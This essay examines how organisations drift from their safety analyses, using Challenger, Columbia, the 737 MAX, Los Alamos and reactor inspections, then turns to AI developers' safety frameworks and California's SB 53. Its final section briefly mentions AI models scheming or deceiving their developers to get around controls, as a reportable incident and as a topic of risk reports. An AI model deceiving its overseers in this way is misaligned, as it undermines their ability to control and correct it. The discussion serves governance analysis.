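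The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, which is scathing about both Boeing and the FAA but quotes extensively from internal documents. In June 2016, for example, a Boeing employee wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the aircraft far out of trim, a concern Boeing did not resolve.

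This happened to Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. A sensor gave false readings, and the pilots countered MCAS as it activated more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. It required crews to use the existing "runaway stabiliser" procedure if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't, and it listed nine possible signs of a faulty sensor. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the FAA, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency, when responding mattered more than working out the cause.

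That argument is reasonable for the first few seconds of an emergency, but it assumes pilots would recognise the emergency as a runaway stabiliser. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee that the cues were significantly different. She added that the list of signs did not identify an MCAS failure and that the FAA had not required any training. Boeing did describe MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

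The premise was now that pilots who had read the directive would respond correctly. This might have been true, but it needed its own evidence, such as simulator tests that timed ordinary airline crews as they dealt with a failed sensor and all the resulting alarms. The FAA also estimated the risk to the fleet and projected further fatal accidents if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying. The committee's staff discussed this decision under the heading "Gambling with the Public's Safety". Any such risk estimate depends on how often pilots recover, a figure the Lion Air crash had put in doubt.

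Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that the aircraft was compliant and concluded that the regulatory system needed repair.

### What took the place of the missing analysis

**NASA treated past survival as evidence of safety.** Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared NASA's reasoning about the O-rings to Russian roulette. Each safe landing made the next flight seem less risky, though nothing about the joint had improved. The 112 flights on Smelser's slide have the same problem, because a flight on which the foam stayed in place is not evidence of what happens when foam hits the wing. Before *Columbia*'s last launch, the ramp was known to have lost foam on six flights, and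 two of those losses had gone unnoticed at the time. Even if each loss had a one-in-five chance of destroying the orbiter, there would have been about a 26% chance that all six flights survived.

NASA also counted near misses as successes. In December 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle *Atlantis*. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, part of an antenna mounting. The commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that without the plate, the heat of re-entry might have burned through. NASA changed the material that had come off the booster and treated the matter as closed. Fourteen years later, few people seem to have remembered the flight as a warning about debris.

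**NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue.** After the first known loss of ramp foam, in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, with no mention in the paperwork of correcting the cause. By 1990 officials were describing foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long it took to prepare the orbiter for its next flight. They also began calling foam strikes "in-family", or within previous experience.

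These labels changed the standard of comparison. An engineer who asks whether a strike is in-family compares it with earlier strikes instead of with the design requirement, which allowed none. Comparing a new valve with the installed one during change screening is the same mistake. In 1997 a change in how NASA made some of the foam caused unusually heavy shedding. The tank project tried fixes over nine flights, and managers closed the anomaly when shedding returned to an "acceptable level", which was roughly the level before the change and still violated the design requirement.

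**People reused a premise that the evidence had refuted.** In February 1985 a chart at NASA's top-level readiness review described the O-ring damage as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". NASA had formally stopped counting on redundancy more than two years earlier. Some managers still counted on it because they believed the second ring would fail only if the parts in a joint fitted unusually badly, and only after the joint had opened. That may have been true of most joints. But NASA had reclassified the joint because of the exceptions, and nobody had written the managers' belief into the official list of critical parts, where others could have challenged it.

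The 737 MAX is the clearest example. Just after two Lion Air pilots had been unable to save their aircraft, the FAA issued a directive that still relied on pilots to diagnose the problem quickly and correctly under stress. The FAA could argue that the directive gave them more information than the Lion Air crew had.

**Marshall fixed a problem with the leak test but did not revise the safety case.** The leak test on the booster joints blew air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so Marshall raised the pressure. The higher pressure also blew holes through the putty, which directed hot gas onto the ring at ignition. On the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second. Russell and Mulloy told the Commission they had known about this effect. NASA accepted it because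 it wanted assurance that each ring could seal, but it did not re-examine the original premise that the putty would keep the gas away.

NASA twice let the deadline for analyzing a known problem slip while it continued with shuttle flights. The tank project's report on the October 2002 foam loss was due on 5 December, although NASA planned to launch STS-113 on 10 November. The due date then slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return, so two shuttles were to fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss. Similarly, after O-ring damage in February 1984, NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of the seals. Thiokol was due to finish by 30 May 1984 but did not give its final answer until August 1985, and eight shuttles flew in between.

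NASA had practical reasons for not waiting. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the crew it was collecting from the International Space Station would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. NASA had also committed to launching the station's Node 2 section on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board concluded that the schedule had influenced many decisions in the months before *Columbia*'s launch, although senior managers denied that there had been undue pressure.

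A requirement can weaken in the same way a deadline can. According to a critique of NASA's return to flight after *Columbia*, published by SpaceRef, mandatory tasks became "goals" when they proved difficult. The critique warned that staff would conclude that nothing was mandatory.

### Vaughan, Rasmussen and Dekker

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study of *Challenger* by looking for misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that she planned to test for it by identifying broken rules. But in her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she concluded that managers had mostly acted within NASA's rules and culture. Her explanation was the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually redefine something abnormal as normal. Engineers find unexpected damage, analyse it and decide that it is tolerable, then compare later damage with what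 they have already tolerated.

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. The February 1985 briefing is an example. Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis that cold made it more likely that gas would get past the rings. By the time the analysis reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because senior managers cannot read 18 pages on every component.

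The Presidential Commission was less forgiving than Vaughan. It found that NASA's rules had required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently did not know about this one. NASA's own history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, summarises the Commission as finding that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The disagreement affects the remedy, because NASA could replace negligent managers, but their replacements would probably make similar decisions if Vaughan is right.

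*Columbia* is some evidence for Vaughan's account, because a different group of managers repeated the pattern 17 years later with a different component. But the evidence is not fully independent, since Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in which the Columbia board compared the two accidents.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, emphasised pressure more than culture. In a 1997 paper he described an organisation as working within limits set by money, workload and safety. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to reduce effort. Together these pressures move the work towards the safety limit, even though each person's adjustment is sensible. In a system with several layers of protection, crossing that limit often has no visible effect because the other layers still work.

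This fits the months before *Columbia*'s loss well. In monthly briefings to NASA's head, more than half the slides typically covered the days of schedule margin left before Node 2, so managers could see exactly how close they were to being late. They had no similar figure for foam, and the Board found that NASA had not adequately analysed the trend in foam losses.

Sidney Dekker developed these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011), arguing that complex systems can fail through many small, reasonable-looking steps without any part breaking first, and that the bodies meant to prevent accidents can contribute to them. The booster leak test contributed literally, and NASA's safety office contributed through its 99% estimate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) adds that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting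 analysis.

The 737 MAX case fits all three theories less well. The FAA issued its directive nine days after the Lion Air crash, so there was little time for pilots' difficulties to become normal. The committee's account of cost and schedule pressure during Boeing's earlier development work looks more like what Rasmussen described. But the decision to keep flying was a single choice made quickly under uncertainty, so calling it drift would be misleading.

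### Objections to the theories

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event turned out overestimated how likely that outcome had been. Shuttle managers had many other problems to worry about. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver on the booster joint, told the Commission that people in the programme considered the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things".

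Defenders of the theories can point to warnings from before the accident. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice president that a failure of the joint could kill people, and asked for a team to fix it. Vaughan also reconstructed what people knew at each launch over several years, rather than working backwards from the night before the accident. This evidence answers part of the objection, but investigators look for memos about the part that failed, and nobody has counted the equally serious warnings about other parts that turned out to be safe.

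The choice of cases is a more serious problem. *Challenger*, *Columbia* and the 737 MAX are famous because people died. To find out whether accepting anomalies leads to accidents, a researcher would also need to study organisations that accepted them and had no accident. Vaughan, Rasmussen and Dekker did not make that comparison in these works. Hunterston B shows that an operator can respond differently to a breached limit, but one contrasting case is not enough to estimate how often drift leads to an accident.

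Critics also object that the theories do not predict anything. Every organisation adapts its practices, and observers tend to call this experience unless an accident leads them to call it drift. Vaughan had described the pattern seven years before *Columbia* broke up, but a reader of her book could not have predicted that foam would cause the next loss, or when. Rasmussen's practical answer was that organisations should make their safety limits visible, so that staff can tell when they are approaching one.

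An operator can check whether its reasons for operating still agree with its analysis even if it can't predict accidents. In February 1985, anyone with the official list of critical parts could have seen that NASA no longer credited the "redundancy" on the chart. In October 2002, someone could have compared Smelser's slides with the tank's design records and found that the ramp had changed.

However, a strict check would have stopped the shuttle by early 1984, when NASA began accepting erosion that the design did not allow for, even though 14 more flights landed safely before *Challenger*. A manager who grounded the fleet in 1984 could not have proved afterwards that it had been necessary.

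## Monitoring that detects a departure from the safety case

Change screening reviews only proposed changes, so it can't catch drift, such as train drivers learning to cancel a warning buzzer by reflex. To detect drift, an operator has to take measurements while the system runs and compare them with the claims in the submitted analysis. The operator also needs to monitor its own decisions, since a plant in good repair can still be operating under many temporary permissions.

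### Tying a measurement to a claim

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement tied to one claim in a safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim is in doubt. Suppose the maker of a self-driving car claims that the car's backup steering will rarely have to take over. The number of takeovers per million kilometres becomes an indicator when the maker ties it to that claim and decides how many would be too many. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires developers to define such indicators.

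*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600 treats two kinds of indicator. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators, such as unexpected takeovers by a backup system, should give warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the leading indicators with later accidents and recalibrating them if they predicted badly.

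Ratiu and colleagues found many published examples of indicators but little explanation of why monitoring them keeps a system safe, so they wrote out that argument. It requires the developer to define enough indicators, keep them up to date, collect breaches reliably and find their causes in time. The developer must then respond by revising the safety case, changing the system or restricting its use, for example by lowering the cars' speed or grounding the whole fleet. The researchers also listed 11 ways their argument could fail. For instance, a large safety case contains more claims than anyone can monitor, and an indicator may be breached too late for the developer to prevent an accident. They had not yet tried the argument on a real fleet.

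Under UL 4600, a breached threshold means that the associated claim is false, but a claim can also be false when no indicator has crossed its threshold. An operator can use its list of assumptions to decide where to place indicators. They are most needed where a failed assumption would cause serious harm and would otherwise go unnoticed.

Some of these conditions can't be measured directly. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The safety engineers want to know how often the car fails to detect a pedestrian, but the car can't count pedestrians it didn't detect. The engineers who built the detector may suggest substitutes, such as the uncertainty of its software, or the weather and time of day. One way to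 estimate uncertainty is to run several versions of the software and check whether they agree. This check wouldn't reveal a pedestrian whom every version missed with high confidence, so the developer should record why it expects the substitute to track the quantity it replaces.

### An aircraft that taxis by itself

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add an exposure, such as ten taxi runs or a thousand flight hours, to an indicator's measurement and threshold. They link each indicator to a claim in the written argument and to a barrier in a diagram of how an accident could develop. They use the argument to identify the claim in doubt and the diagram to calculate how much a weaker barrier raises the risk.

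They also want each indicator linked to the part of the argument that explains why it matters, and each measurable quantity in the argument linked to an indicator.

The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway's centreline, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. One barrier disengages the neural network when it loses track of the centreline, for instance because something obscures the markings. The example's numbers are illustrative.

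| Stage | Evidence about the barriers | Estimated chance of leaving the runway | Risk level |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Before service | The network fails to disengage in 8 of 32 tests | 0.000016 | Low |
| The operator lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging | 4 failures in 10 taxi runs | 0.000024 | Low |
| Emergency braking also acts later | Braking works about 96% of the time | 0.00024 | Above the approved target |

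The barrier succeeded in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Denney and Pai allowed at most two failures in ten runs, so four failures breached the threshold. Adding the ten runs to the 32 tests lowered the estimated success rate to 30 in 42, or 71%. The four failures also suggested that the markings were harder to see than expected, which raised the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%. Together these changes made the accident 1.49 times as likely as in the approved analysis.

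The official risk level stayed at "Low" because each level covers a wide range of probabilities, so a manager who looked only at the level would have missed a 49% increase. After the second relaxation, the risk was about 15 times the approved figure, which could be calculated without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the ratio over time, since a steady rise can reveal drift before the risk reaches the next level.

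The monitoring also keeps the safety case's original definition of a failure. If the operator lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network, a late disengagement still counts as a failure because the safety case required an earlier one. Changing the definition to match the new practice would remove these failures from the record.

The threshold in this example is too sensitive for practical use. A barrier that still fails a quarter of the time, as it did in the tests, would fail more than twice in ten runs about 47% of the time, and four or more times about 22% of the time. Staff who got an alarm at nearly every other check would soon ignore it. Ten runs are also too few to show that the barrier has deteriorated.

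The operator ran the old tests before relaxing the barrier, so combining them with the new runs may also misrepresent how the barrier performs now. The ten later runs alone give a success rate of 60%, compared with 71% for the combined data. An operator using this method should therefore decide which earlier evidence still applies before averaging it with new results.

### Why accident counts reveal so little

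Suppose a safety case claims at most 0.1 serious events a year, or one every ten years. If events occur independently at a rate of exactly 0.1 a year, the expected number in two years is 0.2, and the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−0.2) × 0.2^*k* / *k*!. The table gives the probabilities for this rate and two higher ones.

| True rate per year | No events in two years | Two or more | Three or more |
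|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1, as claimed | 82% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 12% | 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 59% | 32% |

Three events in two years would be very strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of seeing that many if the claim held would be only about 0.1%. Two events, with a chance of about 1.8%, would also be hard to attribute to luck. But if the true rate were three times the claimed rate, two or more events would occur in two years only about 12% of the time. The operator would more likely see none and might take this as confirmation that the safety case was right.

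Detection improves only slowly with more years of data. To have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a tripled rate, with a false alarm risk of about 5%, the operator of a single plant would need a threshold of six events and 26 years of data, which is too long to wait. An airline or a car maker could collect the same amount of data in a year from 26 similar vehicles, if a problem in one did not affect the others.

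Making every threshold very low would not solve this either. Even with a threshold of two events in two years, there is about a 16% chance of at least one false alarm over ten successive two-year periods. With dozens of indicators, some will cross their thresholds by chance. UL 4600's rule that a breach makes the claim false is therefore too strict for small counts. It is more practical to set one threshold at which somebody must investigate and a higher one at which the operator must restrict or stop the operation.

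Frequent, less serious failures give much more information than serious events. Suppose the claim of 0.1 events a year depends on a valve that operates once a day, and the analysis assumes that it sticks one time in 100. The expected number of failures over two years is 7.3. A threshold of 14 failures would have a false alarm risk of about 1.8%, the same as a threshold of two serious events. But if the valve stuck three times as often as assumed, the count would reach 14 about 97% of the time, whereas the threshold of two serious events would have a 12% chance of detecting a tripled rate of those events.

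The valve count can't reveal dangers unrelated to the valve. For example, an unexpected chemical reaction could make serious events more common while the valve keeps working perfectly. The operator therefore still needs the accident count to find out whether it chose the right early signals.

### When indicators stop working

Operators tend to choose indicators that are easy to collect, such as the number of training courses completed or actions closed on time. Neither shows whether a worker can isolate a leak within the time the analysis allows. A timed drill takes more effort but tests this directly.

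An operator can also stop applying a threshold after a breach, as when NASA came to judge foam shedding against its usual level instead of the design requirement. An operator can have good reasons to change a threshold, as EDF did at Hunterston B when it revised its analysis of cracked bricks. The operator should justify the new value with evidence about the claim, get the same approval as for the old value, and keep the old threshold on the chart so that readers can see how far it moved.

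Ratiu and colleagues propose eight further indicators that show when the first set is failing. The table paraphrases four of them.

| What the operator sees | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| An accident happens although no early indicator crossed its threshold | The early indicators measure the wrong things |
| An indicator breaches again before staff have analysed the last breach | Staff have more alarms than they can handle |
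| Staff cannot find the cause of a breach | The operator does not collect enough diagnostic data |
| Breaches continue after a restriction | The restriction is too weak, and the operator may need to stop |

The second sign is useful because the operator can detect it from the dates of the breaches and of the completed analyses, without anyone having to admit to ignoring an alarm. The operator should also agree in advance what restriction applies while a breach is unexplained. Otherwise, the team with the backlog has to decide whether its own delay is acceptable.

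### Monitoring the decisions themselves

Operators can find many departures from the analysis in their own paperwork. They can count temporary justifications, track their age and look for incidents that staff keep closing with the same explanation. These measures need no new sensors, but they are easy to distort.

| Measure | What a rising figure may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open justifications | More of the operation lies outside the analysis | The operator merges several problems into one document |
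| Time since discovery | Temporary arrangements are becoming permanent | A replacement document restarts the clock |
| Extensions and movement of the end date | The permanent correction is not getting closer | Staff measure lateness against the latest revised date |
| Justifications that share staff, equipment or an accident | Safeguards may conflict or fail together | Separate teams approve each document |
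| Incidents closed with the same reason | The explanation or the correction is wrong | Staff word the same reason differently |
| Incidents involving a credited control that led to no change in the analysis | Nobody is checking what incidents mean for the claims | The incident record does not name the affected claim |

Area G at Los Alamos shows why the first measure is not enough. According to DNFSB's list, the contractor N3B had six justifications there, one covering ten of the 24 problems it had declared and another covering five. A manager who saw only the count of six would have underestimated how much of the analysis was in doubt. Two of the entries were expired temporary cases, so measuring age from the date of each new document would also have understated how old those problems were.

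At Area G, the replacement analysis expected in 2023 was repeatedly delayed. Gutowski (2024), in *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending January 5, 2024*, recorded that five justifications from 2021 were still in place and that N3B had asked to extend them to 28 February 2025. If DOE agreed, they would have lasted more than three years, against a recommended maximum of 12 months. DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) gave a new target in June 2026.

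| Date of forecast | New analysis due to take effect | Months to go |
|---|---|---:|
| May 2022 | By the end of 2023 | 19 |
| January 2024 | By the end of September 2024 | 9 |
| June 2026 | By the end of September 2026 | 4 |

Each forecast left less time until the target date than the last, but over about 49 months the date slipped by 33 months, or about two months for every three that passed. Someone deciding on an extension in January 2024 could have used the earlier slip to judge whether nine more months was realistic.

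DOE's *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues* (2024) covers 3,898 safety issues of all kinds at nine contractors. Assessors judged that the contractors had managed about three-quarters of the issues adequately. The issues they handled badly tended to be complex or to involve near misses. Eight of the nine contractors had each determined the causes of only 1% to 23% of their issues.

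The assessors also found 90 cases in which equipment credited in a safety analysis could not perform its function and the contractor had not determined why. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether a failure was due to chance or was a sign that the failure rate assumed in the analysis is wrong.

At one site, a falling object narrowly missed killing someone. The contractor rated the event as less serious than its own procedures required and did not do the fuller investigation they called for. Over the next three months, two more objects fell that could have killed someone, and the contractor underrated those events too. A register listing the three events together, with the rating and reason for closing each, would have made the repetition obvious.

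Six contractors missed a total of 25 worsening trends. Their technical specialists relied on other staff to report statistically significant increases, but those staff often lacked the expertise to recognise early or indirectly related signs. Rare accidents present the same difficulty, since waiting for a statistically convincing count can mean waiting for the accident itself. A specialist who understands how the problems are connected may be justified in acting on two or three of them.

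Probst (2024), presenting DOE's assessment, explained how contractors' own measurements had hidden delays in correcting problems. Some contractors tracked whether staff completed actions by the scheduled or rescheduled date, but paid too little attention to how long the problem had existed. Averages hid the worst cases from senior managers. Two contractors had left problems with fire protection systems unresolved for more than ten years. Commercial US reactor operators aim to finish corrections within six months, or by the next refuelling shutdown if they can justify the wait. They send requests for extensions to managers at a higher level.

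A small number of recorded problems is not necessarily a good sign either. According to Probst, DOE contractors at sites with 7,000 to 15,000 people each recorded 1,000 to 2,100 issues a year, while a typical commercial nuclear plant with 600 to 1,000 staff records about 12,000. The commercial plants' figures include trivial matters such as handwritten corrections to work instructions, so the higher count does not show that those plants are less safe. But at some DOE sites, ordinary workers found it hard to report anything. One contractor required several days' training before staff could enter a problem in the system. If managers there rewarded a falling count, they might be rewarding staff for not reporting problems.

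### Following one system from the analysis to the plant

Indicators measure only what their designers thought to include. An inspector can find mismatches they miss by choosing a piece of equipment and comparing every stage of its history with the safety analysis. The NRC says it inspects US reactors this way because modifications can alter or disable important design features over the years, and because it has no performance indicators for this part of plant safety.

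Under NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025), a team visits each site every four years and spends about 420 hours on the work. It examines at least five pieces of equipment, two modifications and seven change screenings or evaluations. For an emergency pump, the inspectors could work through these steps:

1. Find the accident in which the analysis relies on the pump, and the flow and starting time it assumes.
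2. Check the supporting calculations and drawings against those values.
3. Compare test results with the conditions the pump would face in the accident, including heat and humidity.
4. Look through the maintenance records for repairs that keep recurring, which may point to a design fault.
5. Ask operators to demonstrate any manual action the analysis relies on, and time them.
6. Go and look at the pump.

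The inspectors try to keep their choice of operator actions confidential so that the demonstration reflects ordinary performance. They also favour equipment with little margin and features that routine tests do not fully check. For example, a pump may pass its monthly test with clean water at room temperature and still fail in a hot, steam-filled room.

Each inspection covers only a small sample. Suppose a plant has 200 important components and ten of them no longer match the analysis. A random sample of five would include at least one mismatch only about 23% of the time. The NRC improves on this by choosing equipment where a fault would matter most, but a clean inspection is still weak evidence about the components it left out. When inspectors do find a mismatch, the operator should look for the same mistake elsewhere.

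Workers can do part of this tracing themselves. In June 2026, according to DNFSB, staff at the Los Alamos plutonium facility noticed that a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, held more material than its posted limit allowed, so they stopped work and reported it. The amount was within the analysed limit, and managers believed someone had changed the governing procedure without updating the notice. The old notice was stricter than necessary, so it caused only a pause. If the procedure had become stricter, the same mistake could have left workers following a limit that was too high. The managers planned to check the notices on other gloveboxes.

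Tracing fails when the inspector only compares documents with each other. The drawing, the maintenance record and the safety analysis may all agree because someone copied them from the same source. The NRC lets its inspectors use records for areas they can't enter, which is unavoidable when a room is highly radioactive. Inspectors then need physical evidence from elsewhere, such as a measured flow or a camera inspection, before concluding that the equipment matches its description.

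DOE's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026) similarly covers selected systems at the plutonium facility, including its ventilation, from their safety classification to their operation and maintenance. Safeguards that consist of rules for people are harder to inspect by walking around a building, so DOE's assessors spent fiscal years 2020 to 2023 examining whether such safeguards worked reliably, as DOE's *Independent Assessment of Specific Administrative Controls for Nuclear Safety* (2024) explains. Most of the temporary controls at Area G were rules of this kind, so an inspector there would need to watch the work as well as read the procedure.

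### Periodic reviews

Some premises become outdated without any fault in the plant or mistake by its staff. Scientists may learn more about earthquakes, or a town may grow closer to the site. Nuclear regulators in many countries require a thorough safety review about every ten years, partly to catch these changes. These reviews, like the five-yearly offshore ones, can also reveal small changes that have added up.

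The main weakness of this monitoring is that it is slow. DNFSB's inspectors reported in May 2026 that federal officials had approved a new earthquake hazard analysis for Los Alamos earlier that year, replacing the 2009 version. The laboratory's contractor had worked on the new analysis for many years and added much new data about the ground beneath the site. The 2009 version remained the engineers' approved reference for about 17 years, even as evidence for the new estimate accumulated.

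The operator should not hold important new information until the next scheduled review. If early results suggest that earthquakes could be much stronger than the analysis assumes, the operator has a discovered condition and should evaluate it immediately. To check whether the operator did so, the review team can later list the important findings since the last review and the date someone first assessed each one.

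### Reviewers outside the operating organisation

Outside reviewers can question an assumption that everyone inside has come to accept. In 2024 DOE's reviewers and DNFSB's staff examined N3B's draft analysis for Area G in parallel. DNFSB reported that each team found safety concerns the other had not. Some of the DNFSB staff's questions led DOE to require corrections, either before approval or as a condition of it.

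One of the staff's objections was that a reason N3B gave contradicted the known plans for the site. N3B had written that Area G was a "limited life facility" and did not justify new fire suppression systems. But workers may be removing and treating waste there for the foreseeable future, and further large projects are already planned. A reviewer who checked only the fire calculation would not have noticed this contradiction.

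DOE answered that it could not establish how well sprinklers would control this type of fire, and that the dose calculations contained enough caution without them. The staff replied that DOE's standard method already required some of that caution, so it was unclear whether DOE could also use it to justify leaving out another safeguard. They agreed that the calculations contained additional caution for the current work, but wanted DOE to reconsider fire suppression when Area G takes on more hazardous tasks.

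External review works best when reviewers can see the system, talk to the people who use it and raise concerns before managers commit to a decision. A reviewer who receives only a finished document can check its logic, but may not learn that staff routinely work around a procedure. A reviewer can also become too familiar with an operator after many years. Bringing in a different specialist for some of the work helps, as long as they have enough time to understand the plant.

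Reviewers also need the authority and staff to follow up. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* reported that DNFSB had lost its quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to take formal action. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of campaign groups, had warned that the board needed a quorum to issue recommendations, demand reports from DOE and hold hearings. DNFSB's inspectors continued to report from Los Alamos, and in June 2026 they warned that federal oversight there might not keep up with the growing workload, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026).

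## What AI developers publish, when they must revise it, and disputed releases

A reactor operator can check a decision against one safety analysis report, but an AI developer has several documents written for different readers, and a decision can agree with one and contradict another. Until recently, no law required developers to follow any of these documents. California's law has done so since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules in August 2026.

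### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework sets rules for all of a developer's models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it defines two *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards or a halt. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards.

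OpenAI's staff prepare an internal Capabilities Report with the test results for a covered model. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also prepare an internal Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each and the evidence that the safeguard works. A group of managers called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

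The framework also includes a form of change screening, which applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. One example is letting customers retrain a model, if the existing report would then no longer reasonably apply. The screening question is much the same as in the US reactor rule, but the framework has nothing like that rule's eight criteria for answering it. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

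OpenAI's framework covers discovered conditions in much less detail. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this and no default for what happens to the model in the meantime.

A system card covers a single model and usually appears on the day the model comes out. In a risk report, the developer argues that a particular danger from a model is acceptably low, as DeepMind did for scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Risk reports are therefore the closest of these documents to a safety case.

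### Separate frameworks for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have each added a second framework for legal purposes. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before California's law took effect, instead of submitting its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to these policies. She says the compliance document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

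OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under the California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its governance framework define a dangerous level of cyber ability in nearly the same words, but they set different requirements for a model that reaches it. The Preparedness Framework requires specific safeguards, including some against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. In the governance framework, OpenAI lists no specific safeguards, but promises "appropriate" measures and no release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. An outsider can check whether a named safeguard is missing, but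 to challenge OpenAI under the governance framework, they would have to dispute its judgement of what is acceptable.

The newer document is broader in other ways, covering harmful manipulation, loss of control, and how OpenAI responds to incidents. But a reviewer first has to check which document contains a given promise, because the legal duty to comply may not extend to both.

### What California and New York require

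California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

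The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law does not require the justification to show that the risk is still acceptable. An offshore operator in British waters, by contrast, needs the regulator's acceptance before a material revision takes effect.

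A developer must also publish a report, which can be a system card, when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. British nuclear operators also write their own procedures for modifications, though in their case ONR can insist on approving parts of them.

SB 53 is weaker on discovered conditions. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But most of the definition covers only incidents that have already injured someone or caused a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed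 to provoke it. The law does not require developers to revise a model's published report after an incident. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape a penalty for saying it complied, but the law has no similar exemption for failing to comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

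According to Gallagher, New York's RAISE Act is based on the same requirement as SB 53, that companies publish safety frameworks and follow them. Both laws could lose their force if Congress overrides them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

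### When the EU code requires an update

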